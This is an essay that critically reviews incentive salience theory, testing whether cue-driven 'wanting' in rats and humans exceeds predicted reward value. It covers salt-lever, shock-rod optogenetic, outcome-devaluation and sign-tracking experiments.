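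Salt might be special, because rats are born with a response to it. Dickinson and Nicholas tested this in 1983 with a version of Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment. Some rats pressed a lever for salt solution and received water without having to press, while others pressed for water and received the salt solution without having to press. When the experimenters made them deficient in sodium, both groups pressed about equally. The extra pressing depended on having received salt in that place, but not on the lever having produced it. This looks like a Pavlovian effect, in which surroundings that predict salt make the rat more active. Even with salt, the rats did not seem to connect its new value with their memory of what the lever did.

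Dayan and Berridge take the contrast as a reason to think that Pavlovian and instrumental valuation may be separate processes, and they add evidence about dopamine. They cite Dickinson, Smith and Mirenowicz (2000) as showing that rats on drugs that block dopamine receptors can still go through incentive learning. Such drugs do weaken a cue's power to motivate. So a rat could learn normally that an outcome has become valuable, while the outcome's cues motivate it less than usual. This is close to what incentive salience theory would predict, since the theory separates an animal's knowledge of a reward from the power of the reward's cues to motivate it.

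However, the dissociation does not show that there are two separate stores of knowledge. Dayan and Berridge also discuss an explanation by Daw, Niv and Dayan, who suggest that a model and a habit compete to control an action, and that the more certain one prevails. Suppose a thirsty rat's model values pressing the lever at 3, give or take 2, because the rat has never tried sugar water when thirsty. Its habit values pressing at 1, give or take 0.5. Thirst has not changed the habit's estimate or its uncertainty, so the habit controls the action. One taste of the sugar water might narrow the model's estimate to 3, give or take 0.3, and the model would then take control.

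On this view the rat could already estimate the new value but did not trust the estimate enough to act on it. Responding to a cue may require less certainty, because the brain has to predict only what follows the cue and not also whether an action will work. The same knowledge could then affect behaviour by two routes, and dopamine might matter more for the Pavlovian one. The theory predicts that rats with little training, and therefore weak habits, should need the taste less. It explains less well why Dickinson and Nicholas's two groups pressed equally. If pressing came from habit, it is unclear why sodium deficiency should have increased it at all.

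Another possible explanation is that the brain makes two kinds of prediction, which reach different distances ahead. It might learn from experience a general prediction of how good things will be, which it can carry back through many steps. It might also make specific predictions, such as that salt is about to enter the mouth, and send them to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where inborn circuits could respond according to the body's needs. If specific predictions fade quickly with delay or distraction, they would reach a cue immediately before the outcome but not an action several steps earlier.

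That would account for both the salt lever and the flap. Salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, so the lever could trigger the specific prediction of salt. A rat that presses a lever for food must still walk to the tray and open it, so pressing would depend mainly on the general prediction, which is slow to change. Being in the cage could also produce a weak expectation of salt, which might explain why Dickinson and Nicholas found that salt-deficient rats pressed whatever lever was there. The explanation also fits an experiment published in 1995, in which incentive learning made little difference to the last action before the food and more difference to earlier ones.

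Dickinson has described a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty, and the thought of watermelon was still enough to send him looking for more. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls and saw the fruit, and when he put it in his mouth he gagged.

The salt experiment and the flap experiment differ in several ways besides timing, so neither can establish this explanation. A direct test would keep the lever and the salt but put a gap of several seconds between them. If specific predictions fade quickly, a newly deficient rat should be much less attracted to the lever than Robinson and Berridge's rats were. If separate totals are the right explanation, the attraction should be only slightly weaker, because of ordinary discounting. The experimenter would first have to check that the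 rats had learned to avoid the lever despite the gap, because delays also weaken Pavlovian learning.

### What is left for "wanting"?

A critic can use any of these theories to give the same reply to the salt experiments. Whether the brain uses a full model, stimulus substitution or a separate total for salt, it predicts something about the outcome and works out what that outcome is worth to the body now. The result is a present Pavlovian value that changes at once, changes only for the right cue, and can change back when the need has passed. Dayan and Berridge themselves describe the revaluation as "exactly what a model-based system ideally could produce".

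A defender might say that a value is only a number and that something must turn it into walking, grasping and nibbling, and the critic can accept this. On the critic's account, present Pavlovian value drives behaviour with dopamine's help, and "wanting" is a name for the value when it does so. The value needn't be conscious or pleasant, so Robinson and Berridge's distinctions between "wanting", "liking" and conscious desire survive. Even the finding that dopamine blockers weaken cues but leave incentive learning intact fits this account, since a drug could stop a value from affecting behaviour without changing the value.

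This version of the renaming charge is much harder to answer than the one that relied on cached value. But it implies that a cue's attractiveness should follow the current value of the outcome it predicts. If a treatment made a cue far more attractive without changing the animal's estimate of the outcome's value, the critic would have to explain the increase by something other than value. The salt experiments can't provide such a case, because the salt really had become good for the rats.

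## Cues that attract beyond any predicted worth

Experimenters have looked for cues that attract an animal more than their outcomes are worth by acting directly on the brain, with drugs or light, while leaving the outcome unchanged. If a cue then becomes more attractive while every reasonable prediction of the outcome's value stays flat or negative, we could not predict what the animal will do even with a perfect model of what follows the cue.

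In his 2023 paper *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge argues that cues sometimes attract more strongly than their predicted value would explain. He grants that people and animals usually want what they expect to like, but thinks desire can separate from expectation because the two follow different rules and depend on different brain mechanisms. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* defends the kind of view he rejects, that to desire something is to expect, in a certain way, that it will be rewarding.

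He offers two laboratory examples, "wanting what is remembered to be disgusting" and "wanting what is predicted to hurt". The first, the salt lever, separates "wanting" from memory. Only the second, the pain example, could separate it from present prediction.

Berridge also mentions addicts who crave drugs they don't expect to enjoy, but a drug can be worth taking for other reasons, such as relief from withdrawal.

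### Amphetamine and a cue for sugar

Pavlovian-instrumental transfer is a simple version of the test. The experimenter injects amphetamine, which increases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of trained rats and compares how often they press a lever for sugar when the sugar cue is on and when it is off. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* cites work by Wyvell and Berridge among the evidence that stimulating dopamine in this region increases incentive salience.

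*Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* describes a similar experiment with corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a chemical messenger involved in stress. An injection of 500 nanograms made rats press more for sugar only when the cue was present. Amphetamine had produced a very similar pattern at the same sites in the same rats.

Restlessness can't explain why amphetamine increased pressing only when the cue was present, because restless rats would press more with or without it. It is less clear whether a higher predicted worth can be ruled out. The lever had always produced sugar, so we might expect rats that valued sugar more to press more without the cue too. But in the incentive learning experiments, an outcome's new worth was slow to affect pressing. A critic could therefore argue that amphetamine raised the predicted worth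 of sugar at once but increased pressing only through the cue.

### Two cues in a row

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a two-cue experiment that comes closer to separating how strongly a cue attracts from the predicted worth of the sugar. Rats learned that an early cue came before a late cue, and the late cue before sugar. Once the early cue appeared, a trained rat could predict everything that followed, so the late cue added no information. But the late cue was closer to the sugar, and the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the late cue.

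After training, the experimenters gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine to make their dopamine systems over-responsive, a change called sensitization, and waited a month for it to develop. They then recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum while the rats encountered both cues and the sugar, on some days after a fresh dose of amphetamine and on other days without one.

To see what the competing accounts predict, suppose sugar is worth 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. Without the drug, the late cue is worth 2 and the early cue is worth 1.8. Suppose also that the drug doubles whatever it acts on.

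| What the drug doubles | Early cue | Late cue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, until the rat relearns its stored values | 1.8 | 2 |
| Kappa | 1.8 | 4 |
| The predicted worth of sugar | 3.6 | 4 |
| Every response alike | 3.6 | 4 |

The drugs increased firing to the late cue but not to the early cue or the sugar. Sensitization and a fresh dose each had this effect, and combining them produced the largest increase.

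That pattern, in the row for kappa, counts against a general increase in responding. It also counts against the claim that incentive salience is the prediction error, because a late cue that the rat fully expects should produce no error. And if the drugs had made sugar more pleasant, we would expect these neurons, which also respond to pleasant tastes, to have fired more when the sugar arrived.

A critic could still explain this pattern by predicted worth. If only the cue just before the sugar evokes a specific prediction of it, then raising the predicted worth of sugar would also leave the early cue at 1.8 and raise the late cue to 4. The kappa formula gives the same numbers because it, too, revalues only the immediate reward.

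But this reply implies that the drugged rats predicted better sugar than they got, since their neurons responded to the sugar itself no more than before. The rats received sugar during the recordings, so they should have corrected such an overestimate from trial to trial. If firing to the late cue stayed high throughout a session, the reply would be hard to defend.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that its main result is a firing rate. Zhang and colleagues take the nose-pokes as confirmation that the rats "wanted" the late cue more. But any rat that had learned when the sugar arrives would go to the dish at that point, so the nose-pokes don't show what the neurons were signalling.

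### A rod that gives shocks

That something painful has negative value for a rat is much less open to dispute than how much the rats valued sugar. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) stimulated the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward. They used optogenetics, in which a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, and laser light from a fibre in the brain then makes those neurons fire. Control rats got the same fibre and light, but a virus without that gene.

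They first showed how strongly this stimulation can direct a rat's choices. Some rats received the light whenever they earned sugar, and others whenever they earned an infusion of cocaine. By the fourth day, when they could choose between the two, the rats took the reward paired with the light 87% of the time, whichever it was. Control rats chose the two rewards about equally often.

Other rats then encountered a 9 cm metal rod, wrapped in electrified wire, that stuck out from the wall of a chamber. Touching it gave a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamps. The light came on whenever the rat was within 2 cm of the rod. The rod took up less than 2% of the floor, so the rats could stay away from it.

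The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away from it. Many kicked bedding at it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats received five shocks on average in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. Like the control rats, they flinched at each shock, but they came back within seconds or minutes. On the third day, 14 of 21 nibbled or chewed the rod, which no control rat ever did, and often got shocks in the mouth.

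Warlow and colleagues next put an opaque barrier in the middle of the chamber. All five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times each. The five control rats crossed once at most and got no shocks.

*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports that the same laboratory repeated the experiment with more rats. The light stimulated every kind of neuron in the region in one group, and only neurons with D1 receptors, a main type of dopamine receptor, in another. Both groups took about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than two for controls, even though the experimenters removed any rat that reached 20. Stimulating neurons with D2 receptors or neurons that release CRF did not attract rats to the rod. So the effect is repeatable, at least in this laboratory, and it depends on which neurons fire.

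The experimenters don't think the rats "wanted" to be shocked. Warlow and colleagues describe rats that hovered over the rod, sniffed it closely and sometimes seemed to hold a paw back, until a paw or nose came too near. Nguyen and Berridge likewise suggest that the rats "wanted" the rod as an object, while the shocks may have remained unpleasant. That makes the rod much like a lever that rats nibble because it predicts sugar, except that the rod predicts pain.

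### Did the rats come for the light?

The most serious objection to the shock-rod experiment is that the rod predicted the light as well as the shock. If the shock is worth −2 to a rat and the light +3, going to the rod is worth +1. A rat with a perfectly accurate model would then go to the rod, and the experiment would show only that rats will accept a shock to get something they value.

Both papers tested whether rats would work for the light alone, by touching an empty metal spout or, for some rats in the later study, poking their noses into a hole. Few rats did so in the 2020 paper. Only 4 of 19 rats from the shock-rod group met the criterion for strong self-stimulation, and those four were no more attracted to the rod than the others. The 2020 result would be a good answer if it were the only one.

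The later results weakened it, because this time the rats, as groups, did work for the light. Rats with stimulation of every kind of neuron made about 267 responses per session that earned light, compared with 11 that earned nothing. Rats with stimulation of D1 neurons made about 607, compared with 12. Some rats never worked for the light, though, and Nguyen and Berridge compared them with the rest.

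| Shocks per session | Worked for the light | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons, first three days | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| D1 neurons, first three days | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| All neurons, fifth day | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| D1 neurons, fifth day | 15.4 | 8.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but only seven rats in one group and four in the other had never worked for the light, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. In all four rows the difference is in the same direction, and the limit of 20 shocks may have hidden part of it. The light's own attraction probably explains some of the rats' interest in the rod. It seems less likely to explain all of it, because the rats that ignored the light elsewhere still took many more shocks than the controls.

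Nguyen and Berridge also point out that a rat could have got the light without a shock by staying within 2 cm of the rod and not touching it, and no rat did. The rats spent between 33% and 44% of the session that close, or roughly half a minute of light for every shock in a full session. A rat that came for the light and sometimes touched the rod by accident would produce similar figures, so this observation is less telling than it seems. Chewing is harder to explain as an accident, and nearly three quarters of the rats in one group, and all in the other, chewed or nibbled the rod at least once.

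The best control is a dummy rod that looked almost the same and delivered the light but no shock. The rats touched it about as often on a day when it delivered the light as on a day when it didn't (18.3 versus 18.0 times in one group and 19.8 versus 19.0 in the other). This suggests that the light itself was not the attraction, since the dummy offered it without the shock. In the 2020 experiment, no stimulated rat chewed the dummy.

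Nguyen and Berridge also conclude from the dummy that the shocks themselves add to the rod's attraction, but their counts of touches don't establish this. The rats touched the dummy more often than the electrified rod, and the controls touched the dummy even more, about 26 times. Rats explore harmless objects a lot anyway, so the light had less room to increase touching. The absence of chewing is better evidence, because rats hardly ever chew such a rod, which left the light more room to increase chewing.

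Warlow and colleagues suggest why the light might not work without the shock. Sugar, cocaine and shock all activate the brain's motivational circuits on their own, while a dummy rod or an empty spout hardly does. Stimulating the amygdala at the same moment might combine with that activity to produce a strong attraction. The critic can use this idea to argue that the combination of light and shock is itself rewarding, though neither is rewarding alone. The tests with the dummy rod and the spout can't rule that out, because neither involves a shock.

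### What happened when the light was off

On the fourth day of both experiments, the rod still gave shocks but the light stayed off. In the 2020 experiment, seven of eight rats cut their touches to less than half, and they kicked bedding at the rod for the first time. In the 2025 experiment, the two groups dropped to about three and two shocks, then rose again to about 11 when the light came back the next day.

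Berridge and his colleagues take this as a sign that the attraction depends on the present state of the brain, as incentive salience should. A permanent cached value for the rod would not disappear so quickly. But a rat that had come for the light would also leave when the light was off. In the 2020 study, every stimulated rat touched the rod at least once on the fourth day and stopped chewing almost entirely after its first shock. The control rats had learned to stay away after only one or two shocks, so the stimulated rats may have learned just as fast once nothing offset the pain.

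Another difficulty is that the laser came on only when a rat was already within 2 cm of the rod, so it was off when a rat set out from the other end of the chamber or climbed the barrier. Some effect of earlier stimulation might have lingered within a session, but that could hardly explain why the rats went back to the rod on the fifth day, after a session without any light. Something they had learned must have brought them close enough to switch the laser on.

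Tests with other cues raise the same problem. Warlow and colleagues had played a sound whenever a rat was near the rod. They later put eight stimulated rats in a different chamber, with no rod, where a nose-poke produced only the sound. The rats poked over three times as often for this sound as for one they had heard in their home cage. Control rats hardly distinguished between the two.

The rats worked for the sound without receiving the light, even though the sound had come with electric shocks, so it must have kept some attraction from its earlier pairings. Defenders of incentive salience can accept this, since their theory has always said that each pairing renews a cue's attraction. Critics will say that the rats had simply learned a positive value for the sound because it had predicted the light or some effect of the light on them.

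The later experiment gave a weaker result. Rats with stimulation of D1 neurons made about 35 nose-pokes on the day when poking could produce the shock sound and 17 on the day when it could produce the safe one. They split their pokes between the hole that produced the sound and a hole that produced nothing, so they had not learned how to get the sound. The result was clearer in a test with smells, where the same kind of rats spent 571 seconds in a compartment that smelled like the rod and 329 seconds in one that smelled like home.

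Together, these experiments show that the value of the shock a cue predicts can't fully explain the cue's attraction. It is still unclear whether the attraction exceeds the value of everything the rod predicts, including the light.

### Did the light make the shock seem better?

Whatever the light's own value, a critic might say that stimulation changed the predicted worth of the shock. The amygdala helps control pain, so the light could have made the shock hurt less. Or it could have made the rats expect something good from the rod during stimulation.

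Stimulated and control rats were about equally likely to startle when they first touched the rod, which is evidence against a complete loss of pain. Partial numbing remains possible, especially in the mouth. The three rats that worked hardest for the light chewed the rod for an average of 140 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for the rats that did not work for the light. Warlow and colleagues accept that numbing might explain this difference, though stronger incentive salience in those three rats might too. They also note that in an earlier study the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their "liking" facial expressions.

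Another experiment in the 2020 paper gives more direct evidence on this. Eight stimulated rats and five controls heard a tone before an unavoidable shock through the floor, with the light on during the tone and the shock. In a later test without shocks, the stimulated rats froze for longer when the tone came with the light than when it came alone. If the light had made shocks less painful or made pain seem desirable, we would expect them to freeze less when the light was on.

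This is good evidence against numbing, but it creates a problem for the kappa formula. If the cue has a learned value of −2 in both experiments, the light must add to that value to make the rod attractive, but it can make the tone more frightening by multiplying the value, for example doubling it to −4. The same stimulation therefore requires different equations for two cues that both predict shock.

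Warlow and colleagues suggest that the situation explains the difference. The rats could avoid the rod and could see where its shocks came from, while the floor shocks were inescapable, came from no particular place and were stronger, at 0.75 milliamps. These reasons are plausible, but they were proposed after the result. The theory will explain the two results more easily than it predicts them until someone can say beforehand which situations turn stimulation into attraction and which into fear.

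### Vigour without direction

Drugs and stimulation might also affect movement. Dopamine could make all responses stronger, or the light could make rats chew whatever was in front of them.

General vigour explains the rats' attraction to the shock rod as poorly as it explains their attraction to the salt lever. The stimulated rats approached the rod instead of fleeing it faster, and they moved less when the tone came with the light. Warlow and colleagues also tested for automatic chewing by giving rats a wooden block while the light went on and off every few seconds. The rats chewed the block no more than usual, and the time a rat spent chewing the rod was unrelated to the time it spent chewing the block.

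Anselme (2025) proposes separating the direction of motivation, which he identifies with incentive salience, from an energetic part that depends on uncertainty. A rat might work harder for an uncertain reward without finding its cue more attractive. Total effort can't distinguish direction from energy, but a choice between two targets can, as when one group of rats chose sugar and the other cocaine. But the choice doesn't show that direction is independent of predicted worth, since an animal that predicts more reward from one option will also choose it.

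### Did anyone measure the rats' predictions?

To show that "wanting" exceeded predicted worth, we would ideally measure a rat's attraction and its expectation at the same time. No shock-rod experiment has done this. The flinches show how the rats reacted to a shock after it came. The rats froze in a different apparatus, where they couldn't avoid the shock. The session without light comes closest, but it shows what the rats expected when the light was off, and they may have expected something different when it was on.

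A rat can expect harm from the rod without trying to bury it, so the time it spends kicking bedding is an unreliable measure of the harm it expects. In the 2025 experiment, the controls spent 129 seconds on the first day trying to bury the rod and the stimulated rats only about 13, which the critic could take as evidence that the stimulated rats expected less harm. But by the third day the controls had almost stopped too, and they had retreated to the other side of the chamber, so their stopping doesn't show that they thought the rod was safe. The stimulated rats could also have expected harm but been too busy chewing the rod to bury it.

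*What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers set the prediction themselves, by telling human participants which pictures of food would bring real juice. The nucleus accumbens responded more to those pictures than to erotic or gruesome ones, and the prediction of juice explained the pattern of brain activity better than how arousing or pleasant the pictures were. This agrees with Berridge's concession that desire usually follows prediction. The experiment doesn't show what happens when researchers intervene with a drug or a laser, but they could use the same method to measure expectation without relying on approach.

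Nguyen and Berridge mention a human experiment that did ask about the outcome separately. Volunteers received a sample shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The experimenters then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave the shock. Several pressed it once or twice, and one pressed it 190 times. They seem to have sought something they had judged to be bad, but they made that judgement before they were bored, and boredom may have made a shock worth more to them.

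## Attraction that outlasts devaluation, and rats that learn alike but approach differently

The salt lever became attractive as soon as salt became good for the rats. In other experiments, the outcome becomes bad but the cue still attracts the animals. On the critic's account, a cue should stop attracting an animal as soon as the animal knows the outcome is worthless, so these cases might separate "wanting" from present value by showing that "wanting" persists after the value falls.

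To devalue a food, experimenters usually let a rat eat it and then inject lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. After one or a few such pairings, the rat refuses the food. The experimenters then present the cue in an extinction test. The cue's model-based value should be low, but its cached value should be unchanged, because the illness followed the food and not the cue.

### Working for a food the rat won't eat

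Dayan and Berridge discuss a 2004 experiment by Holland on Pavlovian-instrumental transfer after devaluation. The cue for the devalued food still made rats work harder at the response that used to earn that food. But the rats put their heads into the food dish less often when the cue appeared. So they had learned that the food was bad, but only one of their two responses to the cue reflected it.

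A cached value contains no information about which food produced it, so it can't explain why the cue increased work for one food in particular, even though it seems the obvious explanation for the response that survived devaluation.

The cue may work as a reminder. During training, a rat that presses the pellet lever often has pellets in mind, so the thought of pellets could come to trigger pressing. The cue would then bring pellets to mind and trigger the press, even after pellets have been devalued. This explanation involves neither a value nor a motive, so specific transfer that survives devaluation is poor evidence for "wanting". General transfer would be better evidence, because the cue makes the rat work harder for a food it never predicted.

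### Does the lever keep its pull?

In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) trained 48 rats with a lever that slid out for eight seconds before sugar solution arrived in a receptacle. They later gave all the rats sugar solution in their home cages. Half received lithium chloride straight after drinking, and the other half had received it the day before.

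The rats that had become ill after drinking now drank little or no sugar solution, but in the extinction test they pressed the lever more than they had during training. They also visited the receptacle less, though this decrease was not quite statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues think the rats may have pressed more because visiting the receptacle less left them more time for the lever. The extra pressing therefore doesn't establish that illness made the lever more attractive.

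Few of these rats were sign-trackers by the usual standard, and all of them visited the receptacle to some degree. Morrison and colleagues split them at the median by how strongly they favoured the lever. Nearly all the change came from the rats that favoured it less. In the other half, neither lever presses nor receptacle visits changed significantly, even though these rats had visited the receptacle almost as often during training.

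Whether a rat approaches because of a cached value or a model may therefore depend more on the rat than on whether it goes to the lever or the receptacle. Morrison and colleagues suggest that, for the rats that favoured the lever, the receptacle itself had acquired incentive salience. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats learned that a light predicted food, and the experimenters then devalued the food. The rats that later turned out to be sign-trackers kept going to the food cup when the light came on, although they had learned the aversion just as well as the other rats.

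*Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* also reports that devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats. But Morrison and colleagues had made their rats ill in the home cage and tested the aversion there too, so it may not have carried over to sugar in the training chamber.

Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) investigated this possibility in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*. They trained rats for 12 days with a lever that came before two food pellets. In their first experiment, they paired the pellets with illness twice in transport boxes, then continued the pairings in the training chambers. The rats began eating more pellets again when they moved to the chambers, so the aversion had carried over poorly. After further pairings there, the rats approached the lever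 much less in the extinction test.

Amaya and colleagues tested whether the rats had simply come to dislike a chamber in which they had been ill. They gave other rats the same injections in the same places without any pellets. Pressing fell more in the rats that had eaten pellets before becoming ill, so a dislike of the chamber can't fully explain the change.

In the most direct comparison, ten rats became ill inside the training chamber and ten in plastic cages elsewhere. Both groups came to refuse pellets in the place where they had been ill. In the extinction test, lever pressing fell by about 16 presses a minute more in the rats that had been ill in the chamber than in those that had been ill elsewhere. When pellets arrived in the chamber again, the rats that had been ill elsewhere ate more of them. The lever had therefore stayed attractive to the rats that still found the pellets worth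 eating there.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Rats that became ill in the chamber took more sessions to start refusing the pellets, so they experienced more pairings of the pellets with illness. The animals were also controls from another project, and eight of the ten rats that became ill elsewhere had undergone brain surgery, compared with four of the ten that became ill in the chamber.

However, a later experiment supports the main finding. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* reports that four or five pairings of the reward with illness in the testing chamber greatly reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. It notes that sign-tracking could still be less sensitive than goal-tracking. Goal-tracking also falls after weaker treatments, such as inducing illness in a different place or letting the rat eat its fill.

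A difference in sensitivity between the two responses fits the evidence better than an explanation based only on place. If the sugar in Morrison and colleagues' experiment had kept all its value in the training chamber, goal-tracking should have persisted along with sign-tracking. The home-cage treatment seems to have been strong enough to change goal-tracking but not sign-tracking.

Most of these experiments count lever presses, which may be too crude a measure. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, compared extinction with omission, in which touching the lever cancels the food. Lever movements fell by similar amounts in both, but the rats stopped sign-tracking in extinction, while many kept sniffing and biting the lever in omission. A rat that presses less after devaluation could therefore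 still be attracted to the lever, so experimenters would need to observe its other behavior toward the lever as well as count presses.

### Trading in a worthless currency

People can learn that an outcome has become worthless without falling ill. In *Asymmetrical effects of posttraining outcome revaluation on outcome-selective Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer of control* (Eder and Dignath, 2016), volunteers played investment bankers. They learned that certain company symbols went with certain African currencies, and that each of three keys earned one of these currencies. They could exchange their earnings for real euros.

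Eder and Dignath then announced that one currency was worthless, another had doubled in value, and the third was unchanged. They showed the symbols before and after this announcement and counted key presses without displaying any earnings. The table gives the average number of presses on each currency's key when the screen showed that currency's symbol and when it showed a neutral one.

| Currency | Own symbol, before | Neutral symbol, before | Own symbol, after | Neutral symbol, after |
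|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became worthless | 33.6 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Unchanged | 32.6 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 6.2 |
| Doubled in value | 32.6 | 10.2 | 39.4 | 18.8 |

The symbol for the worthless currency added about 25 presses before the announcement but only about 7 afterwards. The effect of the doubled currency's symbol hardly changed, going from about 22 presses to about 21. Eder and Dignath interpret this difference as a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. But before the announcement, people already made about 80% of their presses on the matching key while the doubled currency's symbol was on the screen, so there was little room for an increase.

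When the symbol for the unchanged currency appeared, participants pressed its key about 31 times and the key for the doubled currency about 11 times, even though they had been told that the symbol made no difference to their earnings. Anyone interested only in money should have pressed the doubled key throughout.

That doesn't show that the symbols had incentive salience. The volunteers had spent training matching symbols to currencies, and some may have thought they should keep doing it. They may also have pressed from habit, or because the symbol reminded them of a key.

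Other human results vary. Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, note that devaluation did not affect transfer in several experiments. Eder and Dignath suggest that the strength of the devaluation may explain the difference. In another of their experiments, after they mixed a bad-tasting substance into lemonade, the lemonade cue no longer increased people's efforts to obtain the drink. The rats that repeatedly became ill in the training chamber fit the same pattern.

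### Has the prediction become blurred?

When a lever still attracts a rat after its outcome has become worthless, the simplest explanation is a cached value. Dayan and Berridge offer another possibility, which they call defocusing. Over long training, the rat's prediction of a particular food may become a vaguer prediction of something like "tasty food".

They compare this to smelling cooking near mealtime, when we may not recognize the dish but feel as hungry as if we did. If a lever has come to predict only "tasty food", it would stay attractive even after the rat developed an aversion to one sugar solution. The rat might know that the sugar is bad and still go to the lever, because the lever no longer reminds it of that sugar.

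An older experiment can be read in a similar way. Rats that had learned to find water in a maze while thirsty kept going to the water after the experimenter made them hungry, and ignored food in another part of the maze. They switched to the food only after finding it while hungry. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought long training had narrowed the rats' "cognitive maps", so they no longer considered the food.

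A blurred prediction still has some content, which distinguishes it from a cached value. Dayan and Berridge propose testing a food cue with several kinds of reward. If the cue predicts "tasty food", it should make a rat work harder for other foods but not for drugs or sex. If the cue has only a cached value, the rat should work harder for all of them equally. Blurred predictions should also respond to outside information. Someone who reads that London street food is unhygienic might find its smell less tempting, even if they have never been ill from it.

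Holland's result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A general prediction of "tasty food" would not explain why the cue increased work at the response for one particular food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain holds several predictions at once, some precise and some vague, and that a vague one guided the rats' work. But that prediction would have to be precise enough to pick out the right response and too vague to include the food's new value.

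The amount of training doesn't fit well either. Morrison and colleagues found similar resistance to devaluation after seven sessions (175 pairings of lever and sugar) and after fifteen (375 pairings), yet Amaya and colleagues' rats were sensitive to devaluation after 300 pairings. Extended training does lead goal-trackers to direct more of their behaviour to the lever, as Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*. But if blurring develops slowly, the rats with seven sessions should have been the most sensitive to devaluation.

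The larger danger is that a theory with both exact and blurred predictions can explain any result. If the cue's attraction changes at once, the prediction was exact; if it persists, the prediction was blurred; and if one response changes but another doesn't, the rat had both. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that blurring makes model-based and cached values harder to tell apart, and they ask for experiments that better distinguish them.

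Incentive salience theory has the same problem. Robinson and Berridge presented the instant change in rats' response to the salt lever as evidence about "wanting". Morrison and colleagues presented the opposite result, a lever that still attracted rats after devaluation, as strong support for the idea that sign-tracking reflects incentive salience transferred from the reward to the cue. Both interpretations are possible, but we learn little about the theory from either result unless the theory predicts when each should occur.

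Dayan and Berridge suggest that changes in bodily state may revalue a cue more readily than learned aversions do, because an aversion has to compete with the rat's older, pleasant associations with the same food. This can be tested, and the evidence on satiety seems to count against it, since eating their fill of a food reduces rats' goal-tracking much more than their sign-tracking. Still, a full stomach may be a weaker change than a severe lack of sodium.

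Amaya and colleagues' results suggest a more practical rule, in which an experimenter could use how much of the devalued food rats eat in the training chamber to predict how much the lever will attract them. The test would need separate groups for eating and for the lever, so that tasting the food again didn't teach the rats anything before they saw the lever. If rats refused the food in that chamber but the lever attracted them as strongly as before, neither of the critic's explanations, exact present value or poor transfer of the aversion, would account for the result.

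### The same lesson, a different attraction

Researchers can also compare rats with one another, without changing the food. In 2011, Flagel and colleagues recorded dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while rats learned that a lever came before food. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* summarizes the results over six training sessions. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank. In goal-trackers, both stayed fairly stable.

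Both groups had learned that the lever predicted food. The goal-trackers showed this by going to the food tray when the lever appeared, before any food had arrived. The argument for a distinction then runs as follows:

1. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers predict the same food from the same lever.
2. The lever attracts sign-trackers much more than goal-trackers.
3. If a cue's attraction were nothing more than the prediction of its outcome, equal predictions would produce equal attraction.

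If two rats learn the same prediction but only one is attracted to the lever, attraction must depend on something besides prediction. We can't be sure, though, that they did learn the same prediction. Going to the lever or the tray shows that a rat has learned something, but not whether both rats expect the food with equal confidence or value it equally. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, rats collected their sugar on about 97% of trials, usually within a second, and the two halves of the group did equally well. However, a tone sounded when the sugar arrived, so they could have collected it quickly without having predicted it from the lever.

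We could also accept that the predictions are equal but question the second premise. Goal-trackers often nibble the tray, so perhaps the same expectation of food creates the same amount of attraction in every rat and only its target differs. If so, blocking dopamine should weaken both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. However, *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* reports that dopamine in the accumbens core is necessary for learning and performing sign-tracking but not goal-tracking, which makes this explanation less likely.

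This evidence shows that two processes are involved, but it doesn't show that one of them is "wanting" rather than a learned value. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from Flagel and colleagues' recordings. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* concludes from them that sign-trackers, unlike goal-trackers, use dopamine prediction errors to learn. On this reading, the lever attracts sign-trackers because they have learned, through dopamine, to assign it a high value.

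The 2026 review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* argues instead that the recordings challenge a pure prediction-error account. Goal-trackers have also learned what the lever predicts, so the food should no longer surprise them, yet it still triggers dopamine release. According to the review, the results fit better with the idea that dopamine makes a cue attractive. It also cites experiments in which switching off midbrain dopamine neurons while the cue was present disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

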